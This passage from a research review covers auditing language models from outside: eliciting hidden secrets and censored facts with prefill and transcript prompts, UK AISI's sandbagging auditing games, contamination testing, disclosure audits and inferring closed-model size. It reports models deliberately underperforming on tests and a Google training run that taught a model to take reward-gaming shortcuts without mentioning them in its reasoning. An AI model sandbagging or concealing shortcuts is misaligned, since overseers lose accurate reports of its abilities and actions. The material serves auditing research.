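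Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, explicitly include "non-standard affordances", such as having the model complete a half-written user message, in their definition of black-box methods. They trained models to keep one of three secrets: a word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender. A smaller model then had to guess the secret. When the secret-keeping model was asked direct questions, prefilling its reply (with "My secret is:", for example) and having it write the user's message both led to the right guess more than 90% of the time for the instruction and the gender. White-box tools also helped with these two secrets, but less. Neither kind of method worked well for the word, partly because training had strongly suppressed that token.

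Researchers with only chat access still have some good options. Casademunt and colleagues studied Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which often give false or evasive answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The researchers had not planted this behaviour. The models sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently contain the facts. The test had 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts that a good answer might mention.

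Three methods worked best for getting honest answers. The first had the model continue a plain-text transcript that ended with a censored AI's answer and then the label "Unbiased AI:". The second put 16 unrelated questions, each answered truthfully, before the real question. The third fine-tuned the model on examples of honesty unrelated to China. Having the model write the user's message had worked well on planted secrets, but here it made the answers less honest.

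A researcher can include the 16 examples as earlier turns in a conversation, so using them doesn't require control of the template. On three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, the examples worked about as well as the plain-text transcript. On one of the Qwen models, however, fine-tuning worked far better than any other method. Together, ten ordinary replies to each question contained 26% of the facts, while ten replies after fine-tuning contained 73%. None of the training examples mentioned those facts, so the model must have learned them before fine-tuning.

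Detecting false answers required even less access. When Casademunt and colleagues showed a censored model its own reply as if another model had written it, the censored model judged the reply's accuracy nearly as well as an uncensored model did. Linear probes used less compute and did slightly worse on one Qwen model and about as well on the other.

### The sandbagging games

A model that *sandbags* performs worse on a test than it could. This matters because developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute and its partners had a red team train five models. Two underperformed under test conditions by making mistakes like those of a weaker model, and the other three were benign. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging from five sets of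 tests, including science questions, programming, cybersecurity challenges and tic-tac-toe.

The red team could give any model harmless oddities to mislead the blue team. The blue team had the models' weights and a smaller model that it knew to be benign. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours and could analyse replies, try different prompts and use probes. In the second it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to a sandbagging model and at most 50% to a benign one.

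| Model | Truth | Blue team's estimate, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags only on cybersecurity | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Benign, same as the trusted model with inactive layers added | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the team exaggerated its percentage estimates to meet the thresholds.

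In the first phase, the blue team relied mostly on text, which misled it. It found nothing suspicious in Cedar's replies and reported that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment. Yew gave the same answers as the trusted model would have, but its added layers made it look larger, so the team expected more of it and read its ordinary mistakes as deliberate. The team also looked for prompts that produced surprising improvements, but some benign models improved more than Cedar did, even with prompts unrelated to the task.

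In an earlier practice game, the red team had made little effort to hide anything, and reading replies was enough to catch one of two sandbagging models, with no false alarms. Those two models had learned from examples of a model told to do badly, and their mistakes looked more deliberate.

### What probes and one example added

Probes would have led to somewhat better answers in the first phase. The blue team trained them on statements that a model made while pretending to be honest or dishonest. Cedar's deception scores were high across many tests, compared with both ordinary chats and the trusted model. No other model showed this so consistently. But the team did not trust the probes enough to act on them, because it couldn't tell whether they had learned to detect deception or something else.

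That caution was partly justified. The double negatives in Baobab and Oak set off the probes, as the red team had hoped. Maple, a benign model, also had high scores, but they no longer looked high when the researchers compared them after the game with a larger and more varied set of ordinary chats. The probes on Oak did not work at all, which the team discovered during the game when it told Oak to do badly and the scores did not rise.

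Fine-tuning had a larger effect on the outcome. For each test, the team took one correct solution written by Claude Opus 4, trained the model on it repeatedly, and measured how much the model's score on the whole test improved. One solution can't teach much science or programming, so a large improvement suggests that the model had been holding back. Cedar improved most on the tests where it had been sandbagging most, and the team went from judging that it wasn't sandbagging to being almost sure that it was.

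The team did not have time to try this on cybersecurity, the one subject where Oak sandbagged, and wrongly lowered its estimate for Oak. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points. Oak gained only 13 points when the red team switched its sandbagging off, so the example must have taught Oak something as well as countering the sandbagging.

Benign models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, so it remained under suspicion, and the trusted model gained 10 points on one set of reasoning tasks. In tic-tac-toe the opponent always made the same moves, so a model could win every game by copying the example. The blue team also kept the stage of training with the best score. The best of several noisy scores is usually a little too high, which makes benign models look more suspicious.

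One-example training was therefore better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. A developer who only wants to know the most a model can do can train it this way and use the higher score, without deciding whether it was sandbagging before. An auditor who has to decide whether a model was sandbagging needs to know how much a benign model would have improved, and the improvements of sandbagging and benign models overlapped.

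The rules favoured the white-box methods in one respect, because the red team could train its models to defeat text-based tests but not probes. The final game also had only one blue team and two sandbagging models, so the scores can't give reliable detection rates.

### How the 2024 claim holds up

The sandbagging games support Casper and colleagues' claim more than AuditBench does. Researchers failed to expose Cedar in 160 person-hours using text alone, but did so in the next 80 using fine-tuning. In AuditBench, the best white-box tools were less successful than the best black-box ones and, on half of the models, made the agent slightly worse on average.

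This last result is a reason to test tools before relying on them, but a poor reason to withhold access, because an auditor who has the weights can ignore a tool that doesn't help. Having the weights also gives the auditor control of the raw prompt, and so the ability to use AuditBench's most successful methods, which don't examine the model's internals. The advantage of a downloaded model over a closed one is therefore larger than one would infer from the white-box tools' scores.

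Fine-tuning does not always require access to the weights. Casper and colleagues mention that OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through its API. A company could let auditors train a closed model on one example and see the new scores without giving them a copy of the model. It could also offer text completion without the chat template. Both would help auditors without requiring them to read activations.

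AuditBench and the games left a large part of the 2024 argument untested. Casper and colleagues put much weight on attacks that use gradients to find inputs that make a model fail, but none of AuditBench's tools used such attacks. They also hoped that understanding a model's internal mechanisms would help show that a failure is absent. AuditBench could not test this because there was always something to find. By the end of the final sandbagging game, the blue team had cleared only one of the three benign models.

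### How far planted behaviours resemble unplanned ones

Researchers made all of AuditBench's main models and both sandbagging models in the final game by training the behaviours directly into Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which doesn't write out long reasoning before it answers. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a model that chose to sandbag without being trained to might mention this in its written reasoning, which would make it easier to catch, or might resist the one-example training, which would make it harder.

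Training a model on one narrow subject can also leave traces that make the auditor's job too easy. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models with planted facts or habits. Subtracting the original model's activations from the altered model's often revealed the subject of the training, even on unrelated text. Cywiński and colleagues had this problem in an early draft, where they trained the model with the secret word on too little unrelated material and white-box tools found the word unrealistically often. They later added ten times as much ordinary chat as secret-keeping material.

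Mixing unrelated data into the training does not reliably make a planted habit harder to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless habits in models with about 1 billion weights, one of which was to bring up submarines whenever a conversation was about the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that the models showed each habit about equally often. Adding unrelated data made the habit harder for activation oracles to find in two of eight comparisons and easier in two, and it made little difference in the other four.

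The training method mattered much more. Activation oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time on average in models that Szablewski and colleagues trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had picked it up by imitating another altered model's replies. The rate fell to 10.8% when the researchers worked the habit into the developer's own preference-alignment data, which is closer to how an unplanned habit might arise. The best results generally also required comparison with the original model, which an auditor may not have.

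These findings suggest that tests on planted behaviours overstate how well white-box tools work, but such tests can also understate it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a behaviour can damage the rest of the model. They examined 80 models from *Pando* (2026), a benchmark whose models use a hidden rule to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car with certain features. The models were noticeably worse at ordinary chat than before the training. When Wang and colleagues planted the same rules by a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on the models that had recovered most of their general ability. Among 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens also worked better on the less damaged ones. A tool may therefore fail on a planted behaviour because planting it damaged the model.

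The most direct evidence comes from behaviours that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd replies to real users' requests and worked out what caused them. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed what a short piece of code does in 26 of 30 replies. The code had inputs called "max" and "min" but did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 replies.

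They then showed another AI model the original conversation and asked whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. This predictor could also consult activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a third tool that describes activations in words. None of these improved its predictions for either of the two models studied. Replacing the predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made no difference.

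Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this is because a planted habit often shows up in the activations as a topic the prompt never mentioned, such as submarines in an unrelated conversation, and an auditor can search for topics that don't belong. But the cause of Gemma's mistake was in the prompt. The tools usually reported both the cause and the behaviour but almost never the connection between them.

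The test covered only behaviours that a change of prompt could explain, and only tools that read activations, so steering and fine-tuning might still help with unplanned behaviours. The researchers found the causes of the behaviours they tested by editing prompts and counting replies, which anyone with a chat API can do.

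## Training details that remain undisclosed

Researchers who download a model can read all its weights and still not know what text the developer trained it on or which behaviour the developer rewarded. They depend on the developer to publish these details, and most developers publish little.

### What developers publish about training

Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the technical reports and other official documents of 41 language model releases against 24 disclosure requirements, all about pretraining. The requirements include naming the largest public datasets the developer used and stating how much computing went into the final training run. Each release scored one point for every requirement its documents met.

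| Kind of model | Releases | Average score out of 24 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 27 | 5.19 | 1 to 10 |
| Fully open | 14 | 16.07 | 14 to 18 |

The gap between the two groups results partly from how Islam and Zaman defined them. They classed a model as fully open if its developer gave substantial access to training code and data, and some of the requirements award points for the same things. The low scores of the open-weight models are more informative. The documents for 23 of the 27 state how much text the developer used, but only five models met the requirement on how the developer acquired the text, two met the one on its languages, and none met the one on its mix of domains. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) applies a different standard with a similar result. None of sixteen notable open releases came with the "data recipe" that the Open Source Initiative's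 definition requires.

Disclosure does not reliably improve from one release to the next. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases from ten model families. The disclosure score fell in 11 pairs, rose in six and stayed the same in seven, and the later releases lost 38 points and gained 28 in total. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over six releases. The report on the first Llama model named the data sources and the proportion of training text from each. No later Llama report in the audit has an equivalent, although the Llama 3.1 report describes data processing in more detail than its predecessor did. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 both scored 17, but Olmo 3 gained three points and lost three others, including the one for disclosing the computing used in the final run.

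A developer could lose points without changing, withdrawing or concealing anything, because Islam and Zaman counted an earlier report towards a later release only if the developer stated that it still applied. Researchers studying the later model still have much the same problem, because the old description may no longer be true. The scores are also less certain than if two people had scored the documents independently, because ChatGPT produced the first version, one author checked it against the documents, and the other then reviewed the results.

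None of the 41 releases met the requirement on contamination, which Islam and Zaman call *train–test overlap*. Some developers publish overlap figures for selected benchmarks, but the requirement covers all relevant benchmarks. All 41 releases also scored zero on outside access to the data, even though researchers can download the data of models such as Olmo 3. A zero in this audit therefore means that the documents fell short of a strict standard, and useful information may still exist.

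The 24 requirements come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies instead of individual releases and also covers closed models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average was 40.69, down from 58 the year before. Its figures imply an average of about 35 for the eight companies with closed models and 50 for the five with open weights. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points in a year, Google's by six and Anthropic's by five. xAI, which was new to the index, scored 14. No company adequately disclosed train–test overlap.

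Part of the fall comes from a harder test. The team that runs the index replaced some indicators and set stricter standards for others, according to Stanford CRFM's results page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies also cooperated less, and 30% of those the team contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% in 2024. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, scored nothing for basic information about the model itself, such as its size. The index is also a year old. It scored OpenAI on o3 and Google on Gemini 2.5, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), and both companies have since replaced those models.

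### What researchers cannot work out without the data

Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 exam questions correctly, or 80%. If 60 of the questions were in its training data and it got all of those right, it answered 100 of the other 140 correctly, or 71%. If 120 were in its training data and it got all of those right, it answered 40 of the other 80 correctly, or 50%. To predict the model's score on next year's exam, a researcher needs its score on the questions that weren't in its training data, and can't calculate that without knowing which ones were.

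Developers can train on benchmark questions without meaning to. Many use a classifier to pick out high-quality web pages for pretraining, and *Gaperon* reports that such classifiers tend to give leaked benchmark questions very high scores. Keeping only the best-rated pages may therefore increase the share of test questions in the training data. Michaelov and colleagues note that this can also happen when a company trains on its users' conversations and some of those users were researchers running a benchmark.

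Without the training data, researchers also cannot trace a behaviour to its source. If a downloaded model keeps recommending the same brand of laptop, the cause could be web reviews, text from another chatbot, or something in post-training. Michaelov and colleagues note that questions about the role of training data often require some combination of the data, checkpoints and gradients. Researchers who have the weights can compute gradients, but only for texts they already have.

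### Testing for contamination

Researchers who can see only a model's text output can name a benchmark, give the model the first part of a question from it and ask for the rest word for word. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (Kocyigit and Yildirim, 2026) cites earlier work that used such prompts to uncover memorised material in closed models, including GPT-4. If a model without web access reproduces a long and unusual passage exactly, the passage was almost certainly in its training data. If it fails, the researcher learns much less, because the model may have learned the answer without being able to recite the question, or post-training may have taught it not to recite.

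Another method is to ask a model the same question many times and treat nearly identical answers as a sign of memorisation. This test is doubtful for assistants because post-training itself makes a model's answers more alike, as Proskurina and colleagues found. A model will also answer an easy question the same way each time.

A third option is to compare the model's score on a published benchmark with its score on new questions of the same kind. A much lower score on the new questions may indicate contamination, or the new questions may be harder. Equal scores don't rule out contamination, because training on leaked questions can raise both scores, as the experiments below show.

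With log-probabilities, researchers can look for text that the model finds suspiciously predictable. Most passages contain a few words that are hard to guess, such as a name or a number, and a model that has memorised the passage will find even these likely. One method that Kocyigit and Yildirim mention therefore looks only at the least likely tokens. If K is the set of these tokens, say the lowest 20%, the score is their average log-probability:

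score = (1/|K|) Σₜ∈K log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

These invented figures are for three questions of ten tokens each, so K contains two tokens:

| Question | Two lowest log-probabilities | Score |
|---|---|---|
| In the training data | −2.5 and −1.5 | −2.0 |
| Not in the training data, unusual wording | −7.0 and −5.0 | −6.0 |
| Not in the training data, formulaic wording | −2.4 and −1.6 | −2.0 |

The test separates the first two questions, but it would wrongly flag the third, because the wording of a standard question such as "What is 15% of 80?" is easy for any model to predict. To set a sensible threshold, researchers need similar questions that can't have been in the model's training data. Questions written after the model's release meet that condition, but they may differ in topic or style. The method also requires log-probabilities for text the researcher chooses. Closed models no longer provide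 these, so in practice the method works only on models with open weights.

Reworded training data is a problem for both text and log-probability tests. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) points out that memorisation tests typically depend on matching text, so they are unlikely to reveal that a model trained on the same problem in different words. The paper calls a training item a *semantic duplicate* of a test question if learning to solve the item is enough to solve the question.

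Researchers who have the training data can search it, which settles whether an exact copy is there. Searching for exact or nearly exact text does badly on semantic duplicates, though. Spiesberger and colleagues found many of them in Olmo 3's training data for two sets of programming problems, CodeForces (from competitions) and MBPP (short exercises in Python). They then applied filters that developers have described in their own reports:

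| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (50 matching characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3 (13 matching words in a row) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3 | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All the filters they tried, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The low figures imply that a developer who reports removing a benchmark from the training data has usually removed only the copies. This does not mean that the filters are faulty, because developers built most of them to catch copies.

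### Following planted test questions through training

Kocyigit and Yildirim planted test questions in the training data so that they knew exactly what had leaked. They continued pretraining four small base models, two from Qwen2.5 and two from Gemma 3, on 25 billion tokens each. They did this twice, once with clean data and once with five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test questions among the first 2 billion tokens. Then they post-trained both versions on clean data. One method was fine-tuning on worked solutions, and the other was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that here rewarded correct answers.

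The contaminated models' scores jumped when the models were trained on the test questions, then fell as pretraining continued. By the end of pretraining, the contaminated base models scored about the same as the clean ones. Post-training restored the contaminated models' advantage to more than 2 percentage points on both benchmarks, with one exception, and the largest lead was about 4 points.

To find out whether the contaminated models had improved in general, Kocyigit and Yildirim also tested them on GSMPlus, which contains altered versions of the GSM8K problems, and on HumanEval, another set of programming tasks. After fine-tuning on worked solutions, the contaminated models gained almost nothing on these tests, so their lead on the leaked benchmarks exaggerated their ability. After GRPO, they also led on these tests, though by less than on the leaked benchmarks. A researcher comparing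 a model's GSM8K and GSMPlus scores would therefore be more likely to notice the leak after fine-tuning than after GRPO.

The leads are small, and the error bars reflect only the limited number of test questions, not chance differences between training runs. Earlier contamination of the starting models also can't be ruled out, because neither Alibaba nor Google has released the models' training data. Such contamination would have affected both versions of each model and might have reduced the effect of the planted copies.

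Even so, a leak, like mid-training, can evidently have an effect that appears only after post-training. Researchers comparing base and instruct models would then attribute the leak's effect to post-training, and they would miss the leak if they checked for contamination using only the base model's scores.

*Gaperon* tested far heavier contamination by continuing to train a model with 8 billion weights on a mix that included the test questions of many benchmarks. The model's average score reached that of Qwen2-7B only when test questions made up 16% of the mix. Larger shares helped less and less, and the model never reached perfect scores. Its continuations of short stories became somewhat less coherent and original, though the grammar hardly suffered.

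They also tried four benchmarks left out of the training mix. Scores on three barely changed, but the score on CareQA, a set of healthcare questions, rose from 39.4% to 56.3%. Someone who used CareQA as a clean check on this model would have found a large improvement there too, and might have concluded that its other scores were sound. The researchers did not post-train the contaminated models, so this experiment does not show whether the effects would have grown or faded in an assistant.

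### What researchers can do with a fully open model

Olmo 3 comes with its training data, so Spiesberger and colleagues could search it for real leaks of questions from four benchmarks. They searched all of the post-training data and a random 1% of the pretraining data. A model first turned each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. For the programming benchmarks, they took at least 100 of the closest matches to each test question, and two AI judges decided which were semantic duplicates.

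| Benchmark | What they found in the training data |
|---|---|
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set |
| MBPP | A semantic duplicate for every question |
| CodeForces | A semantic duplicate for 75.9% of questions |
| MuSR (reasoning puzzles told as stories) | Nothing similar |

The copies of ZebraLogic, a benchmark on which the Olmo team reports scores, were in the reinforcement learning data. The team has since corrected the error. Outsiders could not have found such a mistake in a closed model, or in an open-weight model whose training data is unpublished. Spiesberger and colleagues say it would be unfair to conclude that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated, since other developers' data may be just as bad or worse.

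The figures for semantic duplicates need more caution. MBPP asks for simple functions, such as one that flattens a nested list. Programmers write such functions all the time, so a large collection of code would contain them even if the benchmark had never existed. The overlap still matters because it means MBPP doesn't test whether a model can solve unfamiliar problems.

The 75.9% figure for CodeForces may be too high because the researchers compared each problem with 100 candidates. A judge that wrongly accepted just 1.4% of candidates would find a "duplicate" for about three-quarters of the problems by chance. The first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% in a check against hand-assigned labels, so they added the second. But for 28.4% of the problems, the single closest match was already a duplicate, and false alarms at that rate can't explain so many. The true share is therefore probably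 well above a quarter, though the 75.9% is less certain. That figure could also be too low, because the first judge missed some real duplicates and a search of the remaining 99% of the pretraining data would probably have turned up more.

Checkpoints add information about timing, which is how Šekrst could trace OLMo 2's habit of calling itself an AI to instruction tuning.

Researchers can also repeat part of the training with one change. Spiesberger and colleagues did this to find out how much semantic duplicates raise a score. They estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples were duplicates of any given MBPP question, and applied this rate to MuSR, for which they had found no natural duplicates. They wrote four altered versions of each of 125 MuSR puzzles, 500 in all, and put them in place of 500 of the 10,000 ordinary examples on which they fine-tuned the base version of Olmo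 3 7B. A second copy of the model trained on the original 10,000. They did the same with two Qwen models. After ten passes through the data, the models with the altered puzzles led by these margins, in percentage points:

| Model | The 125 puzzles they had met in altered form | 125 other MuSR puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 | 11.4 |

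The second column is more surprising because it covers puzzles for which the models had seen no duplicate. Removing every leaked question from a benchmark would therefore not fully correct the score, since the leak also helps with the questions that remain. For Olmo 3, however, more than half of the 11.4 points came from the clean model's decline from 57.4% to 51.0% in the second half of training.

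It is also unclear whether the models needed duplicates to improve, or whether other puzzles of the same type would have worked as well. In a separate experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the texts in its own training data that were most similar to MuSR, and its MuSR score barely changed. But those texts contained nothing like a MuSR puzzle, so the experiment does not rule out that practice with the format was enough. Each puzzle had a realistic number of duplicates, but all 125 had them at once, so altered MuSR puzzles made up 5% of the training examples.

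The Qwen results show that this kind of experiment doesn't always require a fully open model. Any MuSR puzzles in Qwen's original training data would have affected both copies equally, so the difference between the copies is still informative. However, the researchers could not use Qwen to estimate how many duplicates a real training set contains.

Even with fully open models, researchers must take some claims on trust. *Gaperon* observes that outsiders can hardly verify that a developer trained a model on the data it published, because they would have to repeat the training at enormous cost. Fully open models are also usually smaller and less capable than the leading closed ones, and their developers may train them differently.

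### A mistake that only Google could report

Neither the weights nor the training data would reveal some of the things that happen during a training run. Google disclosed one such event in October 2026, when *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of earning the reward without properly doing the task, such as writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't work otherwise.

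The shortcuts that the model discussed openly in its reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had trained the model to leave some of its shortcuts out of its reasoning. Google gives this as a reason for its policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

Outside researchers who use Gemini through the API see only summaries of its reasoning. If they had tested the model before and after the penalty, they would have found fewer mentions of shortcuts afterwards and might well have concluded that the model had become more honest. With the weights, they could have compared the full reasoning with the model's final output and found shortcuts it had not mentioned. They still could not have identified the cause, because a model might also learn to leave things out from its training examples or from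 a reward for brevity. Google knew which penalty it had applied and could compare the model's behaviour with and without it.

The figures come from Google alone, and nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement. Outsiders also cannot tell how often other developers have made the same mistake, because a model's reasoning would look just as clean if its developer never noticed the mistake or chose not to publish it.

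## Estimating a closed model's size and design from outside

Developers of closed models often keep basic design facts secret, but some of these facts affect the output in ways that outsiders can measure. Researchers have tried to work out three of them: the *parameter count* (the total number of weights), the *depth* (the number of layers) and the *hidden dimension*, or width (how many numbers represent each token between layers).

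### Why probabilities reveal the width

In its last step before softmax, a model turns its final hidden state, a list h of d numbers, into one logit for each of the v tokens in its vocabulary:

z = Wh

Here W is a fixed table of weights with v rows and d columns. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (v) and a hidden dimension of 4,096 (d), all 100,000 logits are computed from 4,096 numbers, so they can't vary independently.

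Suppose a tiny model has five tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, h₁ and h₂. These are its invented logits after three prompts:

| Token | Rule in W | Prompt 1, h = (2, 1) | Prompt 2, h = (1, 3) | Prompt 3, h = (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | h₁ | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| the | h₂ | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| your | h₁ + h₂ | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| that | 2h₁ − h₂ | 3 | −1 | 7 |
| it | h₂ − h₁ | −1 | 2 | −4 |

An outsider who sees only the logits can notice that the third column is twice the first minus the second in every row. Any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two columns, because the hidden state has only two numbers. In general, the rank of a matrix of logits can't exceed d, the width of the hidden state. It equals d if the prompts are varied enough and W uses all its dimensions. To find the width of a real model, a researcher collects more than d columns and looks for the point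 at which new columns are combinations of earlier ones. Rounding errors blur that point, but it usually still shows up as a sharp drop in the matrix's singular values.

APIs that return token scores give log-probabilities rather than logits. For each prompt, these differ only by a constant, which can be removed by subtracting the average score for that prompt. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, show that the limit of d dimensions therefore applies to log-probabilities too.

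### From a few dollars to hundreds of billions of tokens

Two groups applied this argument to commercial models at about the same time. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, found hidden dimensions of 1,024 for OpenAI's ada and 2,048 for babbage, at a cost of one and two dollars respectively. OpenAI confirmed both numbers. It also confirmed their result for gpt-3.5-turbo but asked them not to publish it. The second group, Finlayson and colleagues, estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden dimension at about 4,096.

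OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to prevent such measurements or make them more expensive. A provider could also mislead researchers, since Carlini and colleagues found a way to make a version of GPT-2 with 768 dimensions look as if it had 1,024. The restrictions made it harder for outsiders to check on providers. Finlayson and colleagues had argued that providers should see the leak as a feature, because customers could use it to identify the model behind an API and detect unannounced updates.

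In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's width can still be found when an API gives only the log-probability of each generated token. They tried their method, NightVision, on 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion weights, including both *dense* models, which use all their weights for each token, and *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of them.

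| Quantity | Models | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden dimension | All 32 | 23% |
| Hidden dimension | Mixture-of-experts only | 9% |
| Depth and parameter count, given the correct hidden dimension | At least 3 billion weights | About 53% |
| Depth and parameter count | Under 3 billion weights | Often over 100% |

The estimated width was exactly right for four models and within 10% for twelve. The worst estimates, all for dense models, were off by 49% to 64%. When Ellis and colleagues had to use their own estimate of the width, the average error in their parameter counts for the larger models rose to about 65%.

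Their estimate of depth comes from response times. When a model reads a long prompt, each layer compares the tokens with one another, so the work grows with the square of the prompt's length ℓ. For a model with L layers, the response time is roughly

T = β × L × ℓ² × d + α

The constants β and α come from timing open models of known design. Since d has already been estimated, L is the only unknown. Depth and width together give a parameter count. In a typical design, each layer has about 13d² parameters, and the tables that convert between tokens and hidden states have another 2vd. A model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000 would have about 8 billion parameters. With 64 layers it would have about 15 billion, so width alone gives a poor estimate of size.

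The constant β also depends on the hardware and software that run the model. If a provider's servers handled long prompts twice as fast as the machines used for calibration, the model would appear to have half its real depth. Even on the researchers' own machines, the Qwen3.5 models needed a different β from the others. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the timing method in varied serving environments.

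NightVision needs 100 billion to 1 trillion tokens for each model, with a median of about 400 billion. At $1 per million tokens, the median would cost $400,000. Nearly all of the tokens are used to find the width, since the timing measurements take only 10 million. NightVision used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 method to reach a similar accuracy.

The paper does not test its method on any closed model, and the method would not work on some of the most capable ones, such as GPT-6 Astra, because they do not return the log-probabilities it requires.

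### Recall of famous passages

Two other methods need only text. Both assume that a model with more weights can memorise more.

In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) estimates a model's size from how well it recalls 37 famous texts, including *Alice in Wonderland*, *Hamlet* and the US Constitution. Each prompt gives the model 4 to 24 words from one of the texts, and the model has to supply the next word. Nearly every large collection of training data contains these texts, so Nikolić assumes that differences in recall come mainly from differences in size. Testing one model takes 123,000 prompts.

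Nikolić condensed each model's results into a single score, z, and fitted a curve to 19 dense open models with 8 to 405 billion weights:

size in billions = 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

Each extra point on the score multiplies the estimated size by about 1.9. The fit is close, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be perfect). Nikolić then left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the other 18. Every prediction was within a factor of two. This test was somewhat easier than predicting the size of an unfamiliar model, because the set included close relatives such as Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B.

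Closed models may be mixtures of experts, which the curve does not describe, so Nikolić reports only a lower bound on each model's size. The bound is either half the curve's estimate or the size of the largest dense open model that the closed model clearly beats at recall, whichever is higher.

For 16 open mixture-of-experts models, all the lower bounds were correct, but they ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. The curve overestimated one of these models, WizardLM-2 8x22B, at 302 billion weights when it has 176 billion. Its bound was correct only because the estimate was halved, to 151 billion. This contradicts Nikolić's argument that, because a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights at a time, the curve can't overestimate its size.

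Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest bound of the closed models, at 433 billion weights. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all had a bound of 111 billion, which Nikolić reads as a sign that OpenAI stopped increasing the size of its models. There is reason to doubt this, because two open models, Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion weights) and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro (1 trillion), also had bounds of exactly 111 billion. One of the dense models used for comparison is that size, so models of very different sizes can get the same bound.

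### Recall of obscure facts

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of difficulty, from the capital of Norway in the easiest to the country where Tadekho Hill is located (Canada) in the hardest. A model can't work out such facts by reasoning, so it must have stored them, and earlier research suggests that a model can store only about 2 to 4 bits of facts per weight.

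After removing 89 ambiguous or faulty questions, Li fitted a line to 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights. If A is the average share of correct answers across the tiers and N is the number of weights in billions, then

A = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀ N

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%. Solving for N gives 10^((0.826 − 0.242) / 0.159), or about 4,700 billion. One more percentage point would raise this estimate by 16%, and ten more would quadruple it, so small changes in the score have a large effect on the estimated size.

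The line has an R² of 0.910. When Li left out each open model in turn, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and the 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction. Some errors were much larger. The line put Nvidia's Nemotron 70B at about 490 billion weights, and Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at about 18 billion.

These are some of the two methods' results for closed models, in billions of weights:

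| Model | Nikolić, lower bound | Nikolić, estimate from the curve | Li, estimate (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 4,700 (1,500 to 15,100) |
| Claude Fable 5 | Not tested | Not tested | 3,500 (1,100 to 11,200) |
| GPT-4.1 | 111 | 122 | 2,200 (677 to 6,900) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 | 866 | 1,600 (503 to 5,100) |
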